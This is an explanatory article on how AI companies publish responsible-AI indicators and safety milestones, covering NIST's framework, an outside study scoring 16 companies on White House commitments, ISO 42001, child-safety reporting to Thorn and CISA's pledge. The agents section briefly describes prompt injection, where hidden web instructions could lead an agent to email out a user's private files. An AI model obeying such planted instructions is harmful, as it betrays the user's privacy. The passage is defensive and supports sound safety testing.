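# Publishing indicators of responsible AI: how a company sets safety milestones for product design and measures progress against them

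## What company-published indicators are and what they are for

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) publish figures and goals to show how they manage the risks of their products. They appear in annual reports on responsible AI, in blog posts about product changes, and in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a new model. A company might state how many products it reviewed before release, how often its chatbot answered safely in a test, or which protections it will finish by a given date. Such a statement is an indicator if readers can use it to judge whether the company is keeping a commitment. The company usually chooses, measures and publishes the indicator itself, which causes much of the argument about these figures.

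The examples in the table below come from an imaginary company that has promised to review every chatbot feature for safety before release.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A stated sign, numerical or yes/no, by which readers can judge whether a company is keeping a commitment | Does the company have a rule that blocks unreviewed launches? Yes or no |
| Metric | A number that a defined procedure produces | The share of launches that went through review, counted from the launch log every quarter |
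| Milestone | A defined state of affairs that the company will reach by a stated date | Every launch goes through review from 1 July |
| Baseline | The value of a metric at the start, against which readers measure change | 60% in the first quarter |
| Denominator | The total against which a count stands | 200 launches in the quarter, of which 120 went through review |

The count of 120 reviews is accurate, but if the company publishes only that number, readers can't tell whether 80 launches went unreviewed or none did.

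These words are used differently in different fields. In *Measurement Guide for Information Security*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri (2024) call any value obtained by quantitative methods a measure, and use "metric" only for results that track progress towards a set target. They also warn that a single measure may not be enough to support a decision about risk.

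### One safeguard, four kinds of measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company changed ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, including those at risk of self-harm. More than 170 clinicians helped, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses from different models. These numbers are activity measures, which count work done, so they would be just as high if the chatbot had got worse.

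A coverage measure is the share of relevant products, people or launches that a practice reaches. For self-harm testing, it might be the share of new models tested before release. OpenAI listed suicide and self-harm among its standing safety tests but did not report this share.

Effectiveness measures record how well a safeguard works under test. OpenAI tested its updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader found that 91% of the replies followed the company's rules for good behaviour, compared with 77% for the previous version. In a separate comparison using a sample of 630 answers, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to cause failures, so the 9% failure rate in the automated test does not show how often the model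 fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports scores of 0.874 and 0.933 for the same two versions in a category labelled self-harm intent. That gap is narrower, but the two sets of results do not contradict each other because they come from different tests.

An outcome measure records harm or failure in real use. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its rules on self-harm became 65% rarer as it rolled out the changes. A bad reply to a real person is a failure in use, so this counts as an outcome measure, though a limited one. Most readers would want to know how many people came to harm after talking to the chatbot. OpenAI did not publish that number, and any company would struggle to obtain it, because it sees the conversation but seldom what happens afterwards. OpenAI did estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible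 suicidal planning or intent, which shows the size of the problem but not how well the safeguard works.

Readers need the baseline to interpret a reported improvement. The move from 77% to 91% is a gain of 14 percentage points, but a company could also truthfully report it as an 18% rise in good replies or a 61% fall in bad ones. If both end points are public, readers can convert between these figures themselves. OpenAI's May 2026 update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%", but gives no starting value. The rise could have been from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

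Security specialists divide things up in a similar way. Schroeder and colleagues sort measures into implementation, effectiveness, efficiency and impact.

### A company's conduct and a model's behaviour

Activity and coverage figures, such as the number of clinicians OpenAI consulted, mostly describe a company's conduct, while effectiveness figures, such as the 91%, mostly describe a model's behaviour. Either can be good while the other is poor. A company can train all its staff and still release a chatbot that fails, and a model can do well on a test that happens to suit it.

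Several company reports mix the two within one structure, which they take from NIST. The institute released its *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use, and is now revising it. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) the work of managing AI risk falls under four functions:

- Govern covers policies, roles, training and accountability. For the chatbot, it settles who may stop a release.
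- Map means working out the setting and the risks in it, such as who will use the chatbot and how many of them may be in distress.
- Measure means testing for those risks before release and monitoring them afterwards.
- Manage means acting on the results: retraining the model, adding a crisis line, delaying the launch, or withdrawing the product and telling people about a failure.

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* explains that the govern function applies across the whole organisation, whereas a company can apply the other three functions to one system at a time. The framework therefore covers a company's conduct and a system's behaviour under different functions. One item under govern is that staff receive training in AI risk. One item under measure is that the company regularly evaluates the system for safety risks and shows that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. Microsoft's *Responsible AI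 Transparency Report* (2026) states that 99% of employees completed the company's latest business-conduct course. Such a figure is relevant only to the training item, and it is weak evidence even for that because responsible AI is one of several topics in the course.

Microsoft arranged its 2026 report under the four functions and added a stage for release decisions. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) also uses the four functions as headings. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) uses seven headings of the company's own, so anyone comparing the two years has to match the headings by hand.

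The headings alone prove little, since the framework has no pass mark and NIST states that its actions are not a checklist. But under the framework an organisation should document the risks it will not or cannot measure, so a list of those risks is worth looking for in a company's report.

### Safety by design

Safety by design means addressing foreseeable harm while designing a product, rather than adding protections after release. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, has worked on the idea with industry since 2018. In a talk on the regulator's *Safety by Design* page, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, compares it with the history of seatbelts, which campaigners began demanding for every car more than 50 years ago and drivers now take almost for granted.

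Her office works from three principles. The provider is responsible for safety, so the burden never falls on the user alone. Users keep their dignity and some control, for example by having the strictest privacy and safety settings on by default. The provider is open about results, which includes publishing an annual assessment of reported abuse and of how well its moderation works.

The idea mainly affects when indicators are set. To catch a harm before launch, a company needs the test and some notion of an acceptable score before launch too. ChatGPT is a mixed case. OpenAI improved how GPT-5 handled psychosis, mania and similar emergencies when the model was already in use. In hard conversations about them, the version released in August 2025 met the company's rules 27% of the time and the October version 92%. But OpenAI also added such emergencies, along with emotional reliance on the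 chatbot, to its standard tests for future models, which made the improvement a design requirement for the next product.

Designers can only design out harms that somebody foresees. Howell (2026) raises this doubt in the title of *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World*, and it is a fair one for chatbots, which people use for purposes nobody planned. It gives a company a reason to keep measuring after release, but a weaker reason to skip testing beforehand, since many harms, including self-harm, are foreseeable.

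### Who reads them

Microsoft wrote in its 2026 report that it is studying what information people need from AI transparency, who needs it and when. The answers differ a good deal.

Inside the company, an indicator is a management tool. Engineers and managers need figures for each product that arrive often enough to change a decision, with a named person answerable for each figure. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, had this use partly in mind when they introduced the company's first report in *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts*. They said its purposes were to "chart our goals, hold ourselves accountable, and earn the public's trust".

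Business customers need results for the product they are buying, in conditions like their own. Microsoft's compliance guidance makes them responsible for ensuring that their own use of AI complies with the laws that apply to them, such as European data protection rules or American health privacy law. A company-wide total of reviews is little help with that.

Regulators need definitions that stay the same from year to year and access to the records behind a figure. Investors probably care most about which failures could bring lawsuits, bans or lost customers, and whether the trend is good. The eSafety Commissioner built a toolkit with investors and venture capitalists, reasoning that they can press young companies on safety early. For researchers, a headline number is close to useless without the procedure, the sample size and some idea of the error. OpenAI provided a little of this when it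 disclosed that its clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings, which is a reason to treat the 52% improvement as approximate.

People whom a product may harm also read the indicators a company publishes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, revised its standard evaluation vocabulary partly with such people in mind. The foreword to its *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) mentions affected communities that use monitoring and evaluation to hold decision makers to account.

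### From pledges to annual reports

Companies were publishing reports on responsible AI before pledges made the practice common. Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018 and says it has published a report every year since. In 2020, it referred readers to its 2019 report.

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government, according to JD Supra's *Microsoft Publishes First Responsible AI Transparency Report*. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists eight commitments, including red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or cause harm) and public reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. The text has no numerical targets or deadlines, so outside researchers had to work out how to score the companies against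 it. The White House described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding rules.

In the same month, Microsoft promised an annual report, which went beyond what the White House had asked for. It published the first on 1 May 2024, announced the second in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), and published the third on 1 September 2026. Companies also publish other kinds of documents. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes a roadmap of safety goals. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains Google's answers to a common international questionnaire, and its account of how the company identifies risks opens with a sentence from Google's own annual report of two months earlier. European law and American state law now require some disclosure.

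By late 2026, attention had shifted towards shared measures. In July, Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit with more than 150 partner organisations, announced a public record of what organisations are doing on responsible AI and an independent annual report based on it. The public will have access from spring 2027. A month later, NIST released a draft method for organisations that want to build their own AI evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

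### Discipline or publicity

Supporters of public indicators think that they change how a company behaves. A company can drop an internal goal without anyone noticing, but once it has published a baseline, its customers, critics and staff can ask about it the following year. The eSafety Commissioner argues that data on how well safety features work would also show other companies which ones are worth copying. There is some evidence that companies will publish unflattering results. OpenAI's addendum, for example, reports that the newer model scored slightly worse than the old one on extremism, 0.925 against 0.933.

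Sceptics answer that a company which chooses its own figures will mostly choose favourable ones. Inman Grant, although she has hopes for published data, complains that the industry offers "selective transparency rather than radical transparency". Szczepanski (2026), in the French press article *Gemini*, judged that Google's latest report was largely aimed at reassuring users and policymakers. In Google's 2025 report, for example, a page headed as a summary of "outcomes" leads with more than 300 research papers and $120 million for AI education, both of which measure activity. The page also lists certifications and an assessment by an outside firm, however.

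Some of the criticism comes from the companies' own side. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) conceded that nobody can meaningfully assess progress if every organisation measures AI risks differently. Rebecca Finlay, who heads Partnership on AI, said that the field has enough principles but lacks proof.

A report can be both good publicity and useful evidence, and a company's motives for publishing it are hard to establish from outside. Readers can more easily ask whether a given number could have come out badly. Unlike a running total of research papers, which can only go up, a test score can fall, provided that the company keeps using the same test and publishes the result either way. OpenAI's self-harm figures only partly meet that condition. The company warned in October 2025 that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones, and its update the following May reported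 improvements on other tests but gave no new value for the 91%.

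## Turning a broad commitment into indicators that can be checked

In 2023, AI companies made a commitment to the US government about "protecting children". The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains only those two words on the subject, in a sentence that also covers privacy, safety research and the empowerment of trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product). Because the wording is so brief, a company could offer almost anything as proof that it had kept the promise, and a critic could reject almost any proof it offered. Before anyone can check the commitment, someone has to decide what it requires, which products it covers, what counts as proof, and when it must be met.

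### From promise to indicator

Suppose a company with a chatbot for the general public has made the same promise. It starts by splitting the promise into separate duties, because it could keep one and break another. Protecting children might mean stopping the chatbot from producing sexual material about children, or it might mean looking after the children who use it. These duties need different tests and probably different engineers. The second is still too broad, since a young user may come across sexual content, encouragement to self-harm or pressure to spend money. The company therefore starts with one protection, stricter content settings on teenagers' accounts.

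The company then sets the scope, deciding to cover its phone app and website in every country but not the version it sells to other businesses. That exclusion may be reasonable if readers know about it. The White House pledges show how much scope can matter. They were originally limited to models more powerful than any on the market, so a company that never overtook the leaders would have had no models in scope. By September the White House had changed the comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model.

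The company then needs a criterion that two readers would apply the same way. People disagree about what counts as "safe settings for teenagers", so a better criterion is that every account whose holder has given an age under 18 has the strict content setting on, and the holder cannot turn it off. An easy way to test the wording is to compare how two colleagues who did not write it decide 20 awkward cases, such as a parent's account that a child shares or a user who turned 18 yesterday. The exercise may also expose gaps. For example, this criterion does not cover a 14-year-old who claims to be 30, so the company could score perfectly while many children use adult settings. The company should state this limitation in the published definition and write a separate indicator for age checks.

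Naming the evidence in advance makes it harder for the company to pick favourable evidence later. Here the evidence could be a count of all the relevant accounts on a set day, plus an attempt to switch the setting off on a sample of test accounts. The company also decides in advance how to treat missing records. Counting them as failures is safer, because otherwise poor record-keeping would improve the score.

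Last come a date and an owner. The owner should be a person who can change the product, which usually rules out an adviser on the safety team. The American secure-by-design pledge for software makers, for instance, gave signatories a year to show progress. The finished indicator might read:

> On 30 June 2027, every account on our consumer app and website whose holder gave an age under 18 will have the strict content setting on, and the holder will not be able to turn it off. The head of consumer products is responsible. We will count all such accounts on that day, test the setting on a sample, treat missing records as failures and publish the result by 31 July, whether or not we met the target.

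A company that published only this indicator would show very little about its wider promise of "protecting children", so it should also list the duties for which it has no indicator yet.

### Scoring 16 companies on eight commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is an outside assessment of all 16 companies that signed the eight commitments. The researchers used excerpts from the original text to divide the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, then scored each company on each one, making 480 decisions in total. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI or Llama 3.3 for Meta.

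The four authors gathered blog posts, technical reports, model documentation and policies by hand, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything they had missed. Two of them separately scored each company on each indicator, giving a source and a quotation for every score, and the whole group settled disagreements. They also wrote a criterion for each indicator and refined it as disagreements came up.

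| Indicator as worded | A company that earned the point | A company that did not |
|---|---|---|
| "Limiting weight-level access to relevant personnel" | OpenAI, which built a service to control access to sensitive resources, including model weights | Cohere, which limits access to cloud infrastructure and sensitive tools but does not mention weights |
| "Empower trust and safety teams" | Google, whose trust and safety team carries out ethics reviews before launch | OpenAI, which formed a Safety and Security Committee but whose documents did not mention a trust and safety team |
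| "Protect children" | Meta, which works with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | Apple, for which the researchers found no relevant evidence |

The results depend heavily on the criteria behind these phrases. For the second indicator, a company had to name a trust and safety team and show that the team had resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed, and OpenAI seems to have failed partly because of what it calls its teams. For the first, Cohere failed because general security did not count. But the recorded reason for Google's point is that only staff with a business need have access, with no mention of weights, so it is not clear that the two companies faced the same test.

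On average, the companies earned 52% of the points. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13%). In the paper's text, Anthropic and Microsoft are tied with OpenAI, but in its breakdown by commitment they have 24 points (80%) and 22 points (73%).

Companies averaged 17% on the security of model weights, the lowest average for any commitment. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and a thief who copied them could run the model. Eleven companies scored zero, and none earned all three points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points each.

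The first version of the paper gave the overall average as 53%. In the later version, the breakdown by commitment adds up to 251 points out of 480, or 52.3%, but the tables for individual companies differ from it by four points. In those tables, Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, by default receives all three points for weight security because the researchers did not regard it as a developer of frontier models. Salesforce receives an extra point for sharing information with other companies. Adding these four points would raise the overall average to 53%. Palantir's three would also raise the weight-security average to 23% and reduce the number of companies scoring zero there to ten, although Wang and colleagues kept 17% and 11 in the abstract they published in October 2025.

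A company's score also depends on how researchers treat indicators that do not apply to it. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-made audio and images, and many companies earned those points because their models produce neither. Cohere received four of its 13 points this way. If the researchers had left those four indicators out of its total, its score would have been 9 out of 26, or 35%, rather than 13 out of 30, or 43%. A company writing its own indicators should mark any such item "not applicable", take it out of the denominator and say so.

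### How much the scores can bear

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scores zero may still be doing something. OpenAI, for example, got no point for a programme to detect insider threats, although the source listed for that score is an article headed "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". Hiring an investigator is not the same as running a programme, but it suggests that OpenAI was doing some related work out of public view.

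Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything, and that a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements quiet. They reply that the pledges were prominent and public, that companies say they favour transparency, and that at least one company earned each of the weight-security points, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. This is a good argument for disclosure, but the 17% figure still does not measure how well companies protect their models. It is especially hard to interpret for Meta, since the commitment concerns unreleased weights and anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.3.

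Some points, though, took little effort to earn. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for external red teaming by taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. IBM had hired an outside company to attack its model but missed the point because it gave too little detail. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no credit for them because it did not show that they covered the required risks. It did earn the point for protecting children through its role in a task force that dates from 2019, four years before it signed the commitments. The study can therefore show that a practice exists, but not that the pledge caused it.

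The researchers also gave a company credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta kept its point for protecting children although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers defend this as a consistent minimum standard, given how vague the promises are, but say it made them doubt whether such high-level commitments mean much.

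Yes/no scoring also hides differences in quality. Companies promised to reward outsiders who find weaknesses, usually through a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first pledges, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that even a bounty excluding many problems with models would arguably comply. The schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. He thought that OpenAI had broken the promise because its bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, giving OpenAI full marks on the same commitment on the grounds that its bounty had expanded to cover model issues, and cited the company's 2023 announcement.

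The bug-bounty score also treats two alternatives as separate requirements, a mistake that is easy to repeat. The White House text lets a company either set up a new bounty or add AI to an existing one. Wang and colleagues scored each option as its own indicator, so Google got only half marks even though it had kept its promise by extending its existing scheme. The average score for this commitment was 34%, but eight of the 16 companies met at least one of the alternatives, so a single indicator that accepted either option would have given an average of 50%.

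The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 42.5%. Time can explain little of this gap, because the groups signed only two months apart and both had at least 15 months before the cut-off. The authors suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better, though Inflection, which was in that group, scored only 37%. Apple signed in July 2024 and had about five months before the cut-off.

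The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 39% for everyone else. Part of that gap comes from how the companies were scored, because membership alone could earn a company two points for sharing information.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%, which the paper describes as substantial agreement. About half the final answers were yes, so random guessing would have produced agreement roughly half the time. The result is about midway between chance and perfect agreement. The paper attributes many of the 117 disputes to ambiguous wording and uneven documentation. Scorers can settle a dispute for one set of scores by discussing it, but a company that plans to repeat an indicator every year has to clarify the criterion, or new staff will have the same dispute.

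Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations from the exercise:

- Commitments should state a specific goal and the evidence that would be enough to show completion.
- They should fit the company or its place in the supply chain. It makes little sense to ask a business that hardly develops models for elaborate protection of model weights. The authors point to the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties.
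- They should let the public verify the result, for example through a report six months after signing that also makes clear what the company changed because of the promise.

The researchers single out an Anthropic web page that lists each of the company's commitments beside the actions it has taken, but note that such a page does not prove the actions are sufficient. They also warn against accepting a company's own assessment. Meta believed it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing details of its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure.

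### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The White House commitments name no owners or deadlines. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published as *Information technology* (2023), addresses both. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, and European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in March 2026.

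Clause 6.2 of ISO 42001 requires an organisation to set measurable AI objectives that follow from its AI policy, monitor and update them, and assign people and resources to them, according to Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?*. Other ISO management standards have much of this in common because ISO (2021) requires them to share clause numbers, titles and core text. High Table's *ISO 27001 Clause 6.2 Information Security Objectives and Planning* quotes the equivalent clause for information security, which requires an organisation to decide in its planning what it will do, with what resources, who is responsible, when the work will be complete and how it will evaluate the results. The chatbot company made most of the same decisions about its teenage accounts.

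Clause 9.1 covers monitoring. Cyberday's *Monitoring, measurement, analysis and evaluation* explains that an organisation defines its performance indicators, the methods that keep its measurements valid, and a schedule for measuring and analysing, and keeps the results as documented proof. ISMS.online's *Requirement 9 Performance Evaluation* states that the organisation itself identifies what it needs to measure. NIST matches clause 9.1 to the item in its own framework on documented and clear responsibilities for managing AI risk.

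These requirements give organisations considerable discretion. The information-security version requires objectives to be measurable only "if practicable". ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* (2023), a draft guide for people who write management standards, points out that a duty to "determine" something does not by itself require a written record. So an organisation could decide who is responsible and when the work is due without writing either down, unless another requirement applies.

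The term "effectiveness" can also mislead. ISO/IEC defines it as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so finishing a training course on schedule counts towards effectiveness even though it is no evidence that a safeguard works when tested.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. These criteria are a useful starting point for a target, but the organisation decides how strict they are. The organisation must also make its AI policy available to interested parties "as appropriate", which is a much weaker requirement than publishing results. A company could therefore meet the standard, and even be certified, with modest objectives that outsiders never see.

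### Choosing between yes/no, graded and numerical indicators

| Type | Suitable when | Example for a bug bounty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | The company either has the thing or does not, or any exception is a failure | Does the bounty cover the chatbot's unsafe behaviour? | A poor scheme and an excellent one get the same answer |
| Graded | Quality matters and the company can describe each level in words | Level 0: no bounty. Level 1: software flaws only. Level 2: unsafe model behaviour too. Level 3: jailbreaks as well | More boundaries to dispute, and the steps may not be equal |
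| Numerical | There is a population to count and a procedure for counting it | The share of valid reports that the company fixes within 30 days | Looks precise even if the definition or the denominator is poor |

A yes/no indicator is often the right way to start, because it takes little data and makes the company define a minimum. Wang and colleagues chose yes/no indicators partly to reduce subjective judgement, and argue that anyone can combine many small yes/no answers into a finer score. That works only if the questions cover quality, because even a hundred questions about whether documents exist would not show whether the documents are any good.

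Yes/no indicators also stop being useful for comparison once everyone passes. All 16 companies earned the points for reporting their models' capabilities and for joining a forum on safety standards, so neither indicator distinguishes between them. Once all its products pass, a company can keep the question as a minimum and add a graded or numerical indicator.

Graded indicators would have helped with the bug bounties, since the schemes that left out jailbreaks would have scored level 1 or 2 instead of passing. But the company has to write the levels before it looks at its own programme, or it will be tempted to set the top level to match what it already does. It should also be wary of averages, because a product at level 3 and another at level 1 average out at level 2, which describes neither.

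Numerical indicators suit work that happens often. They are less useful for rare events, where one case can change a percentage a lot, and readers need a threshold to judge whether a result is good enough. For the teenage accounts, the company could publish both the share with the strict setting on and whether that share reached 100%. A yes/no answer alone would not distinguish 99.9% from 60%, while readers given only the percentage would not know whether the company considered 99.9% a success. With two million teenage accounts, that result would still leave 2,000 without the protection.

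## Setting milestones for building safety into product development

The chatbot company's promise about teenage accounts sets a date for the finished product, but the team building it also needs earlier dates. If the team first tests the strict content setting a week before launch and finds that the model doesn't follow it in long conversations, it must either delay the launch or release a product it knows is faulty. Milestones during development let the team find such a fault while it is still easy to fix.

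### A milestone for each stage

The last column of the table gives a similar-sounding version of each milestone that a company could reach without making the product any safer.

| Stage | Milestone | Record that proves it | Common empty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Before the project gets a budget, the team has listed the foreseeable harms to users under 18, and a manager has approved, changed or rejected the idea in light of them | The dated list, the decision and the name of the person who made it | "We considered safety from the start" |
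| Design | Before coding begins, every harm on the list has a safeguard, a test and a pass mark | A design document that links the four | A safety specialist attended the design meetings |
| Data | Before training, the team has checked every dataset for banned material, using a tool built to find that material | A log of datasets, tools, known error rates and removals | "We filter 100% of our data" |
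| Training or integration | Before building on a model, the team has tested that version or, if the model comes from a supplier, confirmed the supplier's safeguards | Test results for each version, or the supplier's written answers and the team's own check of them | The supplier has a responsible-AI policy |
| Pre-release testing | The version that customers will get meets the pass marks from the design stage | Results for that version, including the failures | "We red-teamed the model" |
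| Release decision | Someone with the power to stop the launch has seen the results and decided | A signed decision that lists the remaining risks and any conditions | A review meeting took place |
| Operation | Staff acknowledge every report of harm within three working days and fix serious faults within a stated time | A log with the time of each report, reply and fix | There is an address for reports |

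The Center for Internet Security's *Secure by Design v1.1 A Guide to Assessing Software Security Practices* (2026), written with the industry group SAFECode, also recommends specific activities for software developers and artifacts that they should produce along the way. Records made during the work are better evidence than those written later for the annual report, when it is easy to tidy up what happened.

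At the data stage, a company can report a perfect score even when its checks have gaps. Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, collects reports from AI companies on how they stop their models from producing sexual images of children. In Thorn's *Safety by Design* annual progress report (2025), the French developer Mistral AI reports that it has audited 100% of its datasets for child sexual abuse material, but a footnote explains that the figure refers to its filter for adult content. Abuse material has features that other images with nudity may lack, such as low production quality, and exploitative images of children need not contain nudity. So Mistral may well have filtered every dataset, but with a tool that was not designed to detect abuse material.

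Mistral's image generation, which Black Forest Labs supplies, also illustrates the integration stage. Thorn noted that Mistral had not yet confirmed what Black Forest Labs does to prevent abusive images. Users who see Mistral's name on the product will hold Mistral responsible, so before launch, a company in this position should find out what safeguards its supplier has.

Google told Thorn that it had developed more than 19,000 adversarial prompts for testing and evaluated more than 700,000 responses in 2024. Anthropic reported that it had stress-tested 100% of its models for this risk. Google's figures measure activity, and Anthropic's measures coverage. In their answers to Thorn, neither company said how often its models failed or what failure rate would have delayed a release. Some tests are also illegal. Meta pointed out that American law forbids creating child abuse images, even to test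 a safeguard. A team that can't legally run a test can set its pass mark on a substitute that its lawyers have cleared, and state what the substitute can't show.

Microsoft and Google both hold reviews before release, and several companies then release in phases. Anthropic typically starts with its own employees, then adds selected customers before opening access more widely. Mistral usually starts with 5% of users. A phased release adds a milestone only if the company decides in advance what would stop it from moving to the next phase. Mistral told Thorn that it first checks that everything is "performing as expected", but that phrase doesn't specify what it expects or whether the check covers child safety.

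Once a product is in use, a company can have a channel for reporting vulnerabilities that doesn't work. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies advised software suppliers to acknowledge researchers' reports within a set time, ideally two or three working days. CISA had recently missed warnings itself, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at GitGuardian, had found keys to CISA's cloud systems in a public code repository, and nine notification emails went unanswered. CISA's platform for reporting vulnerabilities was meant for flaws affecting the wider community, not CISA itself, and the agency learned of the exposure when a journalist asked about it. A yes/no indicator of whether CISA had a reporting platform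 would have shown "yes" throughout. A company can test its own channel by sending in a made-up report and timing the reply.

### Milestones reached once and practices that must spread

A company completes some milestones once, such as publishing a policy, building a filter, or giving someone the power to stop a launch. Others are practices that have to reach every product, or a stated share of them, so they need a total to measure against as well as a date. The chatbot company might commit that by March it will test half its features before release, and that by September it will test all of them.

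A company can easily report that it has built a safeguard as if it had applied it everywhere it is needed. Civitai runs a website where people share image-generating models, including many derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which researchers have confirmed can produce child abuse images. The company has a technique for removing that ability from a model. By the time of Thorn's report, it had applied the technique to one series of models and was testing whether it could extend it to the rest, so most of the models that needed the safeguard did not yet have it.

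A percentage can also leave out a backlog, depending on what it counts. Mistral reported that it had assessed 100% of *newly hosted* models for their ability to produce exploitative material. That figure excludes the models it already hosted, and Thorn lists a process for assessing those as unfinished work for Mistral. A company that introduces a new check should therefore also set a date for completing it on products already in use.

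Products also differ in how many users they have. If a company has 20 products and one of them has 80% of the users, it can cover the other 19 and report 95% coverage while protecting only 20% of its users. Publishing both the share of products covered and the share of users covered avoids this.

### Why AI agents need milestones after release

An AI agent answers questions and also takes actions, such as sending email or running code. Its behavior depends on the model, the tools it can use and what it has stored in memory, and the last two keep changing after release. An agent with ten optional tools can run with 1,023 combinations of them, and few teams will test them all. Two tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read web pages may come across instructions that an attacker has hidden there, which is known as prompt injection. If the agent can also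 send email, those instructions could make it send out the user's private files. Memory creates a similar problem, because testers usually start with an empty memory, while a customer's agent may have months of notes.

A pre-release test therefore covers only the agent as it was on the day of the test. Later milestones work better if an event triggers them, since tools don't change on a calendar. For the chatbot company, they could be:

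- Before any new tool goes live, the team repeats its safety tests with that tool connected alongside the existing ones, and keeps the results for each combination it tried.
- Before any change to how memory works, it tests agents whose memories resemble those of long-standing users.
- Within 30 days of release, and twice a year after that, staff hold a drill in which they switch off one tool for every user, and record how long it took.

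The statement "we monitor our agents continuously" is empty unless the company also says what it monitors for and who acts on an alert.

Companies have started doing this, though mostly before release. Anthropic told Thorn that it had built tools to detect and prevent prompt injection before launching a feature that lets its model operate a computer. But Thorn wrote in *One year of progress protecting children in the age of AI* (2025) that it was not yet seeing meaningful measures to stop people from using agents to automate sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. Mistral, which offers tools for building agents, did not yet have a policy on their use to sexually harm children.

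### CISA's Secure by Design pledge

Software security offers a model of milestones shared by many companies. Makers of business software that sign CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, launched in May 2024, agree to work towards seven goals in the year after they sign. The pledge does not cover consumer products or physical devices.

| Goal | A form of evidence that CISA suggests | Kind of milestone |
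|---|---|---|
| More use of multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password | The share of users who have it, by type of user and method, over time | A share to raise |
| Fewer default passwords, which are the same on every copy of a product | The number of products that still have them | A count to reduce |
| Fewer flaws of a whole class, such as memory errors | The root causes of the company's flaws over time | A count to reduce, though it may rise first |
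| More customers installing security patches | The share of users on each version of a product | A share to raise |
| A vulnerability disclosure policy | The policy itself, which must allow public testing and rule out legal action against good-faith researchers | Done once, then kept working |
| Better entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, known as CVE | Cause and product fields in every entry | A practice for every case |
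| Better evidence for customers after a break-in | The company's policy on which activity logs customers get and for how long | Done once for each product |

For MFA and patches, a company can show progress either through what its customers do or through a change to the product. It could report that more customers use MFA, or that it has switched MFA on by default. This choice is sensible because a company can't control what its customers do, but it also lets the company report whichever looks better. A new default may apply only to new accounts, so a company that wants readers to trust the result should publish both the change and the share of customers the change has reached. Companies can also start with some of their products if they publish a roadmap for the others.

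CISA warned that a company working hard to reduce a class of flaws may report more of them at first because it is looking harder. CISA still counts this as success if the class shrinks in the long run. That is true, but it lets a company present either a rise or a fall as good news. A company can guard against this by stating beforehand how long it expects the rise to last.

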